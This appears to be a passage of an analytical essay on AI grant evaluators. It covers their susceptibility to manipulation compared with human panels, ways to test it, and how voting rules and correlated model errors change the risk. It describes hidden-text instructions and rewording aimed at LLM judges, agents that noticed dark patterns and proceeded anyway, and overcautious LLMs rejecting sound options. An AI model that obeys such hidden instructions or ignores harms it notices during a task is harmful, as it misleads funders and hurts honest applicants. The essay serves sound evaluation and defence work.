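*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) describes an early case, reported by Clarke and Dietz, from TREC, a contest for search systems. One entry was designed to score well with the contest's AI judge, whose method was public. It ranked fifth under the AI judge and 28th under human assessors. Because the trick was aimed at the AI judge, there was little reason to expect it to work on people. A fair comparison also needs tricks designed for people.

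Many websites use what designers call dark patterns, which push visitors into something they didn't intend, such as a box already ticked for an expensive extra. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, gave people and AI agents online tasks on pages containing dark patterns, 600 of them generated for the study and 100 copied from real websites. Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *SusBench*, inserted dark patterns into 55 live consumer websites and compared 29 people with five agents.

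Two other experiments used tasks closer to judging an application. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people and 13 models which of two passages better matched a literary style, sometimes swapping the labels identifying the AI-written passage. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, had 1,201 members of the public and seven LLMs advise investors on schemes, some fraudulent, and then had the investors push back against the warnings.

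| Manipulation | Measure | People | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark patterns (Cuvin and colleagues) | Share of tasks in which the design worked | 31% to 33% | 55% to 79% |
| Dark patterns (Guo and colleagues) | The same | 33% | 32% to 38% |
| Swapped labels (Haverals and Martin) | Change in how often evaluators chose the AI's passage | 14 points | 34 points |
| Investor pressure (Powdthavee) | Share who dropped a fraud warning | 16% to 26% | 0% to 8% |

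People fell for about a third of the dark patterns in both shopping studies, so the results differ only for the agents. The gap is largest for fake signs of popularity, such as invented reviews, which worked in 60% to 94% of the agents' attempts in one study and 6% to 7% in the other.

Part of the explanation may be that Cuvin and colleagues had an AI agent attempt each generated task and used the results to make the trick harder, which favours tricks that agents miss. But they did this only once per task, and the agents also did much worse than people on the pages copied from real websites. Guo and colleagues detected no overall difference, but with 29 young, well-educated participants they could have missed a moderate one. On balance, the agents of 2025 were probably somewhat easier to trick than people, though by less than the first study suggests.

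More capable models may not be harder to manipulate. Cuvin and colleagues report that agents were more susceptible when they used larger models or reasoned for longer, although GPT-5 was manipulated by slightly fewer of their generated designs than the older GPT-4o was.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 22 people and six agents tasks involving 16 kinds of dark pattern and looked at why each group failed. Both struggled with many of the same patterns. People skimmed and clicked out of habit, while agents sometimes noticed the trick and carried on because dealing with it wasn't part of the task. When a page added an extra item to the shopping basket, 70% of the people corrected it, but Claude 3.7 noticed the duplicate and went to the checkout anyway. The shopping results may overstate the risk to a funder, because an AI grant evaluator's task is to find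 faults, so it has less reason to ignore one.

Following a nudge can also be the right choice. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) describes a game in which players chose between baskets of prizes and could pay to see what was inside. Models from 2025 and earlier were much more susceptible than people to nudges, such as a basket marked as the default. But the default was usually a good basket, and offering it raised people's average earnings from 161 points to 175 and those of the small model GPT-4o mini from 143 to 180. Four models earned exactly the same amount as each other when offered the default, presumably because they accepted it almost every time.

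Defaults also influence AI agents when they carry no information. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that agents chose a product about 50% of the time without a nudge and 92% of the time when the page preselected it. Agents set to reason at length still chose it 86% of the time. This is a reason to leave every box empty on the form where an AI evaluator records its scores.

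The swapped labels are more relevant to funding, since some funders restrict AI-written proposals or may ask applicants to declare them. With no labels, the models chose the AI's passage 49% of the time. An honest label cut this to 30%, and a false label naming a human author raised it to 64%. The corresponding figures for people were 55%, 48% and 62%. Lying about authorship instead of disclosing it thus gained 34 percentage points with AI evaluators and 14 with people. The original labels named GPT-4 and Raymond Queneau, a celebrated French writer, but Haverals and Martin found a similar bias in the models when the labels read only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". Matching a literary style is a matter of taste, however, and a label might count for less where there is a method to check.

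Powdthavee's results favour AI, but only the figures for dropped warnings bear on manipulation. Before any pressure, 13% of the human advisers endorsed fraudulent schemes when the investor asked neutrally and 14% when the investor was already keen, while no LLM endorsed any. The advisers were misjudging the schemes, and the investor's enthusiasm hardly affected them. The figures for dropped warnings rest on the advisers' own reports. When an LLM classified what advisers facing a keen investor had written, only 4% to 12% had dropped the warning, but that excludes the many advisers who gave no usable reply.

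The LLMs were also cautious in general. They endorsed sound, low-risk investments such as an index fund only 44% of the time, compared with 78% for people. An evaluator that rejects most proposals is hard to manipulate into approving one, but a funder that used it would also turn down good proposals. The models responded differently to pressure. GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5, while Claude's and Gemini's grew slightly stronger.

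The human advisers were members of the public, but a funder would want to know about professionals. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experimenters varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The judges were swayed by sympathy, so professional experience evidently doesn't prevent this. GPT-4o responded to precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done in the same experiment, and no change to its instructions made it behave like a judge.

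Ignoring such stories isn't always a virtue, since a grant panel may have good reason to care about an applicant's illness or career break. Posner asked in a 2026 lecture, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Applicants can also try to exploit an evaluator that follows precedent, for example by appealing to past approval, which swayed Hwang and colleagues' LLM graders. Combining several persuasive phrases swayed the graders even more.

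The experiments are split on whether AI or humans are easier to manipulate with a single, fixed trick. AI did worse than humans with labels and in one of the two shopping studies, about as well in the other, and better with fraud and sympathy. None of these tests let a manipulator rehearse against the evaluator and keep the best attempt, which is where the AI's disadvantage was largest in the calculation above. The AI is probably easier to manipulate with a trick that anyone can easily refine, and the committee with an appeal to friendship or pity.

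### How far one trick spreads

Because people are inconsistent, committees have some protection against manipulation. In NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, LLMs decided simulated sexual assault cases. They varied less than human jurors and were slower to convict, but they shared some of the jurors' psychological biases. An evaluator that is both consistent and biased makes the same mistake every time, so a trick that works once will probably work again.

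This lets applicants share the cost of manipulating a model. For example, a consultant could spend £10,000 finding a writing style that a popular model overrates, then recover the cost by selling it to 1,000 applicants for £10 each. Nobody can sell a friendship with a reviewer this way. The nearest equivalent with human committees is lobbying over the rules, where one changed criterion can bias every later decision.

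A trick sold to 1,000 customers loses value as more competitors use it. It is also hard to keep secret, since one customer's complaint can expose it, whereas a favour between two people may never be discovered.

Once a funder learns of a trick, it can in principle repair an AI evaluator faster than a committee. It can change the model or its instructions, test the change on old applications and rescore the whole round, provided it kept the files. The repair may not stop the next trick. Committees can also improve quickly, as the Chinese academies did under outside pressure.

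| | Human committee | AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | Time, a contact and a favour owed | About £1 and a few minutes for rewording |
| Rehearsal | A few drafts shown to colleagues | Hundreds of private trials on the same model or a similar one |
| Spread of one trick | Usually one reviewer, but every decision if someone changes the rules | Potentially every application the model reads, at every funder that uses it |
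| Detection | The reviewer may report an approach, but scores alone rarely reveal one | Hidden text stays in the file, but rewording looks like ordinary editing |
| Deterrence | Bans lasting years, which funders seem to impose rarely | Penalties for hidden text, but often none for rewording |
| Speed of repair | Often years, because rules and habits have to change | Possibly days, with no guarantee against the next trick |

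## What standard should an AI decision-maker have to meet?

Whatever measure of manipulation it uses, a funder still has to decide how well an AI must perform before letting it reject anyone. The baseline for comparison could be the funder's existing panel, the best panel the same money could buy, people's record on each channel of manipulation separately, a fixed ceiling on successful attacks, or a lottery. The same AI can meet some of these standards and fail others.

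### The panel a funder has and the one it could have

A natural starting point is to compare the AI with the panel it would replace. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, argue that officials should ask, case by case, whether an algorithm would improve on the status quo. People get tired, forget things and have prejudices, and in groups they also fall into groupthink and leave the work to others. In a report for ACUS, a US government body that advises agencies on procedure, Coglianese lists "susceptibility to overpersuasion" among the failings of human decision-makers.

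Human panels set a fairly low bar. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reviews the evidence. In an Australian study, 59% of funded grants would sometimes have been rejected if the funder had drawn different reviewers. In a study of 6,873 American heart, lung and blood grants, the panels' rankings were barely better than chance at predicting which projects would produce a highly cited paper. That result probably understates the panels' skill, because nobody could observe what the rejected projects would have achieved.

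This baseline excuses any weakness the funder has put up with. If the Chinese academies had considered an AI in 2006, they would have compared it with elections in which hometown ties gave candidates a large advantage, which reforms almost eliminated a year later. Most funders also don't know how often lobbying changes their decisions, so they would be comparing the AI with an unknown number.

A funder could instead ask what else it could buy with the money. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* describes a trial of distributed peer review in which agreement between panels' average scores rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, where 1 is perfect agreement. If reviewers' errors are independent, the correlation between a panel's average and the reviewers' shared judgement rises from about 0.63 to 0.84. A friendly reviewer's score also makes up a ninth of the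 average instead of a third. Distributed peer review was 53% to 65% faster than typical UKRI calls, so reorganising human reviewers might achieve much of what a funder wants from an AI.

But Coe points out in *Metascience comes of age* that nine reviewers are very hard to find, and about two thirds of survey respondents doubted that the trial's process would give them appropriate ones. Nobody can test a panel that doesn't exist, and anyone who dislikes AI can always imagine a better committee. This baseline is useful only if the funder names a reform it could carry out. It could choose from the 38 that UKRI's *Review of peer review* (2023) assessed. The comparison should also count the money the AI saves, which could pay for investigators or for extra reviewers on borderline cases.

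### Limits on each kind of attack

An AI that is harder to manipulate than people on average can still have a weak point, which manipulators will look for. It might end favouritism altogether but overrate one style of writing. This is a good reason to require that an AI be no easier to manipulate than people through any single channel, such as hidden text, wording, status or personal ties.

Applied strictly, though, the rule would exclude almost any LLM. People can't read invisible text, so instructions hidden that way never work on them, and an AI that obeys even one in a thousand would fail. A funder that already used AI could apply the same rule to reject a human panel, because panel members may favor their friends. An AI that is exactly as good as people on five channels could also fail by chance. If the funder's test has an 80% chance of confirming this on each channel, and the results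 are independent, the AI will pass all five only about a third of the time.

A fixed ceiling on the share of attacks that succeed is simpler. The funder might set it at 1%, and lower for larger awards because manipulators have more to gain from them. The funder would need no data on human panels, so it could start testing immediately.

Any ceiling on the rate of successful attacks is bound to be somewhat arbitrary, and it is meaningful only if the funder also specifies how many attempts, how much money and what access to the model the attackers have. In the Gray Swan benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 would have met a 5% ceiling against attackers with one attempt but far exceeded it against attackers with ten. The funder also needs to set a minimum standard of accuracy, so that an AI can't pass by rejecting nearly everything.

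### What happened when funders drew lots

Persuasion has no effect on a lottery among eligible applicants, but neither does merit. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, argued that panels can't rank good proposals accurately and proposed a compromise in which reviewers identify the strongest proposals and winners are drawn by lot from among them. Funders in Britain, Germany, Switzerland and New Zealand have since tried versions of this.

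In 2022, the British Academy began awarding small humanities and social science grants by lottery among applications that met a quality threshold. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy*, found that about 500 more people a year applied, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian applicants. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that more researchers from ethnic minorities were also winning grants. The British Academy says one aim of the trial was to reduce the burden on assessors, but the extra applications also have to be checked against the threshold.

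Funders elsewhere have also been surprised that partial lotteries don't necessarily save time for applicants or panels, according to RoRI's *What do research funders think about experimenting with grant allocation?* A speaker at a discussion summarised by DORA said that applicants in New Zealand spent about as long on their proposals as before, because they still had to pass the initial review. The same speaker thought that lotteries reduce cronyism in small scientific communities. That is plausible, but none of these funders has measured it.

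The best evidence on bias comes from the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), a British funder that draws lots among its second tier of proposals. NERC's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) compares the awards with what other draws would have produced. The gap in success rates between white applicants and others was about 9 percentage points, compared with about 12 in a typical draw, so much of the improvement was luck. Even a draw among all the fundable proposals could not have narrowed the gaps much, because a lottery can't correct bias in the earlier scoring. It can't correct manipulation of that scoring either, because an applicant who gets a friend to lift a proposal into the top tier never enters the draw.

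Tiers also let a small change in score near a boundary cause a large change in a candidate's chance of selection. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) simulated two lottery designs on real conference reviews and found that, in the worst case, changing one review by one point out of ten could shift a paper's chance by more than 30 percentage points. They propose making the chance rise steadily with the score instead. In their example, with two awards for four candidates, the rule doubles each score and subtracts 0.6, so a score of 0.4 gives a 20% chance and 0.7 gives 80%. Results below zero count as 0% and those above one as 100%. The rule sets the amount to subtract so that the chances add up to the number of awards. This limits what a manipulator can gain from a small change in score. But every candidate whose chance is between 0%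 and 100% now gains a little from polishing, whereas candidates in the middle of an ordinary lottery tier gain nothing.

A German foundation for innovation in higher education went further and held the lottery before peer review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) describes its 2024 round. The foundation drew 500 of 5,792 eligible short expressions of interest and invited those applicants to write full proposals. It received 461 and funded 152. Luebber and colleagues estimate that the whole process cost €4.2 million in working time, compared with €13.1 million if every interested applicant had written a full proposal. Applicants were evenly split between this system and conventional review, and only about a third thought the lottery was fairer.

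The design limits how much an applicant can gain by manipulating reviewers, an advantage that Luebber and colleagues don't discuss. Only about one applicant in twelve gets through the draw, so a trick that adds ten percentage points at the review stage adds less than one point overall. Even an applicant who has bribed every reviewer has only an 8.6% chance. The obvious way to cheat is to enter several times through colleagues, which a funder can deter by checking identities and capping entries per department.

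Wang's own study gives some idea of how much is lost by ignoring merit. Wang took 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected and estimated what would have happened if the conference had accepted another 10%. Choosing the extra papers by the panel's average score would have beaten a lottery by 6.6 percentile points in later citations. For an extra 1%, the advantage was 10.7 points. Wang could trace citations for only 70% of the rejected papers, and citations are a poor measure of merit, but the reviewers could evidently judge merit to some extent. A lottery would presumably do even worse against the reviewers' scores if it covered all applications, including the very best.

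The UK Metascience Unit concluded that there isn't enough evidence to call partial lotteries a highly effective tool. A lottery works better as a minimum standard for an AI allocator than as a target. If an AI under attack picks worse projects than a lottery would, the funder should use the lottery.

### The dispute over double standards

These baselines raise the question of whether it's fair to demand more of a machine than of a person. The most influential argument that it isn't concerns transparency. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object to a British parliamentary committee's view that nobody should deploy an AI that substantially affects people's lives unless it can fully explain its decisions. Human decision-makers can't fully explain theirs either, because they are often mistaken about their own motives and invent a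 rationale afterwards.

Zerilli and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, people accept that explanation without a description of her neurons. Judges and officials also explain their decisions in terms of beliefs and aims, and the law accepts this. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that the same kind of explanation should be enough for a machine, and that requiring more could exclude systems that decide better than people do.

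Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but denies that this settles what standard AI should meet. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar conditions, so their hidden workings go wrong in familiar ways. AI systems change quickly and come from different data and goals, so theirs may go wrong in ways nobody has seen. Hill's examples are AI that discriminates in new ways that are harder to detect and AI that threatens humanity's survival. The same reasoning applies to grant review. Funders have had decades to learn that reviewers favour their friends, and they have conflict-of-interest rules for it, but they had no rules for invisible text until applicants started using it.

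Explanations are also a poor defence against manipulation. An LLM that has followed a hidden instruction can still give sensible reasons for its score, and so can a reviewer who is doing a friend a favour. Zerilli and colleagues are therefore right that demanding fuller explanations would do little good here. But their argument doesn't apply to stricter attack tests, which measure the evaluator's behaviour rather than its explanations.

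The main argument for testing AI allocators more strictly is that one trick can work on every application a model reads. A funder can accept this and still hold AI and human reviewers to the same standard, which is the total harm that manipulation causes. If twenty times as many applicants would reword a proposal to sway an AI as would telephone a reviewer, attempts on the AI must succeed one-twentieth as often to keep the total harm equal.

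Accountability is a separate matter. Technopolis Group's *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding* (2026) distinguishes AI that informs a decision from AI that determines it, and argues that public funding is legitimate partly because applicants can contest decisions and a human is responsible for them. In the NEH case, nobody could answer for ChatGPT's reasons. A funder that lets an AI reject applications should at least name an official who has read the reasons for each rejection and will defend them on appeal. Sikimić also objects to full automation, arguing that science needs diversity and exploration, and that the values behind funding decisions have to keep changing.

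People's discomfort with machines isn't always a good guide. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) describe how people often prefer a human decision-maker even though algorithms generally do better. But in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) think it far too optimistic to assume that machines will judge people better because people judge badly, or that adding a machine will improve human judgement. Both papers give funders a reason to measure how well humans and machines decide. Those measurements can't settle whether applicants are entitled to a human decision, though, and a funder might reasonably grant them one even if it means losing some accuracy.

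### One AI, several verdicts

Suppose a funder has 100 awards and 500 applications, exactly 100 of which deserve one. When nobody cheats, a human panel gives 50 awards to deserving applicants and an AI gives 55. A weak applicant who tries to manipulate the decision succeeds 10% of the time with the panel and 20% with the AI. Each success takes an award from a typical winner, and weak applicants who try and fail win nothing.

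If 50 weak applicants try to cheat, the panel makes 95 of its awards in the normal way, and half of those (47.5) go to deserving applicants. The AI makes 90 in the normal way, and 55% of those (49.5) go to deserving applicants. Suppose the best affordable panel would give 60 awards to deserving applicants when nobody cheats, and that only 5% of attempts to cheat it succeed.

| Baseline | The AI's result against the baseline | Verdict |
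|---|---|---|
| Existing panel, 50 manipulators facing each | 49.5 good awards against 47.5 | Passes |
| Existing panel, with 200 manipulators facing the AI and 10 facing the panel | 33 good awards against 49.5 | Fails |
| Best affordable panel, 50 manipulators facing each | 49.5 good awards against 58.5 | Fails |
| No worse on any channel | 20% of attempts succeed against 10% | Fails |
| Ceiling of 5% on successful attacks | 20% against 5% | Fails |
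| Lottery, 200 manipulators facing the AI | 33 good awards against 20 | Passes |

The two comparisons with the existing panel differ only in how many people try to cheat. If the same number of applicants manipulate the AI as manipulate the panel, the AI does better until that number reaches about 83, a sixth of all applicants. If only ten would lobby the panel, the AI stops doing better once 50 try to game it. A funder could estimate how many to expect through anonymous surveys or by searching old applications for signs of tampering.

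The existing panel is probably the right main baseline, provided the funder compares the harm it expects under each system, given how many manipulation attempts each is likely to face. The results for each channel are more useful for deciding what to repair than for deciding whether the system passes. A ceiling makes most sense for attacks that people are immune to, such as hidden text, because the AI would expose the funder to a new weakness.

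### A test a funder could run

A funder could measure both success rates in a mock competition. It would take old proposals that just missed an award, with the applicants' permission, and make a manipulated copy of each without changing the substance. Panels and the AI would then judge the originals and the copies under the normal rules, with no reviewer seeing both versions of a proposal. The originals are needed because reviewers are inconsistent, so some proposals could win on a second reading without manipulation. If 12% of the originals win and 20% of the manipulated copies do, the manipulation accounts for only 8 percentage points.

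Testers have to be allowed to adapt their tactics to each target. A fair test would give them as much time and money to rehearse against the AI as against the human committee, and would include tricks designed for people. The funder should also repeat the test whenever the model changes version.

The number of cases depends on the difference the funder wants to detect. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, with an average of p̄, each arm of the test needs about

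n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the rates are equal, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| True success rates | Manipulated applications per arm |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 62 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 10% and 15% | 686 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,319 |

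The human arm of the test would take the most work. Reviewers in the German scheme spent an average of 1.89 hours on a short proposal. At that rate, having three reviewers assess each of 199 manipulated applications would take about 1,130 hours, and the clean copies would double that. Few funders could spare enough reviewer time to detect a difference between 1% and 2%.

These figures also assume that every case is independent, which is doubtful for an AI. If the testers use ten tricks on 20 applications each, the funder learns mostly about those ten tricks, and the results are worth less than 200 independent cases. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between cases that share a trick, the number of cases required rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, from 199 to about 955. It's better to use many different tricks a few times each.

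A perfect test result can also mislead. If no attack succeeds in 100 independent trials, the true success rate could still be about 3%, because a system with that rate would withstand all 100 attacks about one time in twenty. At that rate, about 30 of 1,000 manipulators would succeed. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, the funder would need about 300 trials with no successes. Even then, the trials would cover only the attacks that the testers thought of.

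Sending reviewers doctored proposals deceives them, and they often work for little or no pay. The funder could ask them beforehand to accept that some proposals may be tests, tell them afterwards which ones were, and promise not to publish or punish individual mistakes. A warning may make reviewers more suspicious, so the AI should get the same warning in its instructions. The funder should also keep the test out of real competitions, where a fake proposal might take an award or a reviewer's attention away from an honest applicant.

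Lobbying is much harder to stage, because experimenters can't create old friendships. A funder that had someone phone reviewers to ask for favours would be tempting them into misconduct it normally punishes, and they would have good reason to stop working for it. The funder could instead ask reviewers how they would respond to such a call, but people who would do a friend a favour may not admit it.

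A funder could measure part of the effect of lobbying by hiding applicants' names from a random half of the reviewers and checking whether those who can see the names score their associates higher than the other reviewers do. This would detect favouritism towards friends but not the effect of a phone call to a reviewer, and reviewers in small fields would often guess who the applicant was. A test that left out lobbying altogether would miss the panel's main weakness but include most of the AI's weaknesses, so the panel would look safer than it is.

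## How do voting rules change what a manipulator needs to do?

A funder can have both people and an AI judge each application and then combine their verdicts. The voting rule used to combine them determines how many evaluators a manipulator has to fool. The calculations below assume that each evaluator judges alone. If reviewers see the AI's verdict first and lean towards it, the calculations understate how easy a mixed panel is to manipulate.

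### One approval or two

Suppose a trick gets a weak proposal past an AI evaluator with probability 0.4 and past a human reviewer with probability 0.1, and the two fail independently. If the funder requires both to approve, adding the human to the AI cuts the trick's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. If either approval is enough, the trick fails only when both evaluators resist it, so adding the human raises its chance of success from 0.4 to 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46.

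Sah and Stiglitz's *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) compares organisations by how they combine reviewers' decisions. If each reviewer independently approves a project with probability p, the project passes with probability p² when both of two reviewers must approve it, and p(2 − p) when either can approve it alone. If honest reviewers approve 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, requiring both approvals lets through 64% of the good projects and 9% of the bad, while requiring only one lets through 96% and 51%.

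The voting rule also affects the manipulator's costs. If each trick works on only one kind of evaluator, a manipulator who needs both approvals has to pay for two tricks and run the risks of both, while one who needs a single approval can choose the cheaper trick. At the prices assumed earlier for rewording a proposal and approaching a reviewer, both tricks together cost about £501, and the cheaper one alone costs about £1.

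### When people and AI protect each other

When a funder requires approval from both a human and an AI, a manipulator who can influence only one of them, such as by phoning the human privately or hiding text for the AI, still needs the other to approve a weak proposal by mistake. That may happen fairly often, because honest reviewers disagree so much. If the human reviewer approves one in five weak proposals, a weak proposal with hidden text that always fools the AI will be funded one time in five, the same rate as if there were no AI.

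Requiring approval from both a person and an AI gives less protection against tricks that work on both, such as inflated pilot results or a famous partner who will do very little. If the person falls only for proposals that also fool the AI, both approve with probability 0.1 instead of 0.04, and the AI again adds no protection.

### Majorities, averages and medians

Suppose a trick fools each of three evaluators with probability 0.3. If they fail independently, it fools all three with probability 0.027 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189, so it fools a majority with probability 0.216. If the three always fail together, the probability stays at 0.3. Majority voting helps only against tricks that usually fail. A trick that fools each evaluator with probability 0.7 fools a majority of three independent evaluators with probability 0.784.

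How easily a mixed panel can be manipulated depends heavily on how many of its members are AIs. With one AI and two people, and the earlier probabilities of 0.4 for the AI and 0.1 for each person, a majority falls for the trick 8.2% of the time. If the funder replaces one of the people with a second AI that always fails when the first does, this rises to 40%, because the two AIs can outvote the remaining person.

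Many panels average scores instead of counting votes. If two people give a paper 5 and 6 out of 10 and an AI honestly gives it 7, the average and the median (the middle score) are both 6. If a hidden instruction raises the AI's score to 10, the average rises to 7 but the median stays at 6. If the AI's honest score had been 4, the same instruction would have raised the median from 5 to 6. One manipulated score cannot push the median past the next honest score.

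Taking the median protects well against an instruction that makes the AI give full marks, but poorly against rewording that adds half a point to its score. A small increase in the AI's score usually raises the median by the same amount if that score is the middle one, and usually has no effect otherwise. Suppose three independent evaluators' honest scores follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of one point. Adding 0.49 points to one score then raises the mean by 0.163 points and the median by about 0.160 points on average.

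### The cost of a veto

Requiring every panel member to approve an award makes undeserved awards rare, but it also means that a rival or hostile insider needs only one rejection to block a deserving applicant. A rival might be one of the reviewers, as when applicants review each other, and an insider might change the AI's instructions. The table assumes three independent evaluators who would judge correctly without interference, and a manipulator who has a 0.3 probability of changing each one's verdict.

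| Rule | Weak proposal wins | Rival blocks a deserving proposal |
|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| Two of three must approve | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| One approval is enough | 65.7% | 2.7% |

If the three always fail together, every figure in the table becomes 30%.

Vetoes also block good options when nobody is cheating. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) had six LLMs check 492 database queries written by other models or by themselves. A committee accepted a query only if every judge approved it. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Committees of four or five accepted far fewer wrong queries but also fewer correct ones because, in the paper's words, "every extra judge is another chance to veto".

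The number of approvals required should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A regulator licensing a dangerous drug has more reason to give its evaluators vetoes than a funder of small pilot grants does. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested this principle with 28 LLMs on tasks such as checking facts and computer code. Choosing the number of approvals to suit the harm from each mistake and the models' error patterns reduced losses by about 16% compared with a simple majority. A method that ignored the correlation between the models' errors achieved more than four fifths of that reduction.

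A funder can also order another review when evaluators disagree, instead of rejecting the proposal. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a person and an AI decide separately. If they agree, their verdict is accepted, and if they don't, a second person breaks the tie. Across six datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and forecasting world events, this method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority of three people and needed 28% to 44% less human work. In most of these tasks, nobody was trying to fool the evaluators.

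With the earlier probabilities of 0.4 for the AI and 0.1 for each person, a trick gets past this system 8.2% of the time, about twice as often as when both evaluators must approve. But a rival with the same power over each evaluator could block a deserving proposal only 8.2% of the time, compared with 46% if either evaluator had a veto. A majority vote of three people would lower the risk to 2.8%, so using the AI to save human work makes manipulation more likely to succeed.

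### AI triage as a veto

AI triage lets an AI veto applications before a human panel sees them. A manipulator still has to fool both the AI and the panel, but a deserving applicant whom the AI rejects never reaches the reviewers, who might have disagreed. The funder also never learns what those reviewers would have said, so its records can make the AI's screening look accurate even when it isn't.

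The "la Caixa" Foundation has people check every rejection. A funder can instead send a random sample of rejected applications to full review, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If 5% of the rejected applications deserve funding, a sample of 25 will include at least one of them about 72% of the time, and a sample of 60 about 95% of the time, though reviewers may still fail to recognize it. Only the sampled applications get a second review, so a funder that finds a serious error rate would have to review the rest as well.

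Requiring several models to agree before rejecting an application protects honest applicants but makes the filter easier to cheat. If three models must all vote to reject, an applicant has to fool only one of them. A trick that fools each model independently with probability 0.3 gets past the filter 65.7% of the time.

According to *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for AI-written papers, had three LLMs review each submission and sent the papers that scored above a threshold to human experts. Scoring a paper repeatedly with one model is an even weaker check. In the Oxford team's experiments, rewording an abstract often made the same model's repeated scores agree more closely, so a manipulated paper could look like an unusually safe choice.

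### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Adding models helps less when they tend to fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 LLMs. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, and so did accurate models from different developers. Buying the best model from each of several companies may therefore add less variety than a funder expects.

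Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, translates shared errors into a number of independent votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli had nine LLMs from seven model families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed.

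Other tests had similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten LLM judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that the median of several LLMs' scores did not reliably beat the most accurate judge on any of seven sets of tests.

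Human errors are correlated too, though apparently less so. Kohli estimates that ten people's votes were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, but the method treats the people as interchangeable, so it would miss habits that particular colleagues share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three LLMs' forecasting errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people from earlier research, so the figures may not be strictly comparable.

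Li and Hai's model shows how much this could matter. They treat each verdict as a mixture of a part that all the models share and a part specific to each model. If a trick fools each model with probability p, below one half, and the shared parts produce a correlation of ρ, it fools the majority of an unlimited panel with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For open-weight models from different families, the average ρ was about 0.59. With p = 0.3, a majority of three such models would fall for the trick about 28% of the time, and a majority of an unlimited number about 25%. Three independent evaluators, at 21.6%, would be safer than any number of these models. Running one model several times helps even less, since the typical correlation between its repeated verdicts was close to 1. These are correlations between ordinary errors,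 and models might be more or less alike in the tricks they fall for.

### Are AI reviews more alike than human ones?

Grant reviewers also give reasons, and a panel is more useful if its members notice different problems. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The researchers then paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another. The two criticisms made the same point in about 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers and about 3% of pairs from two people.

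Part of this gap comes from review length. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms and averaged 4.2, while people averaged 8.8. Two short lists of major problems will naturally overlap more. Multiplying the overlap rates by the average lengths shows that each AI criticism had about 0.9 matches in another AI's review, while each human criticism had about 0.3 in another person's. By this measure, the AI reviews were still about three times as repetitive.

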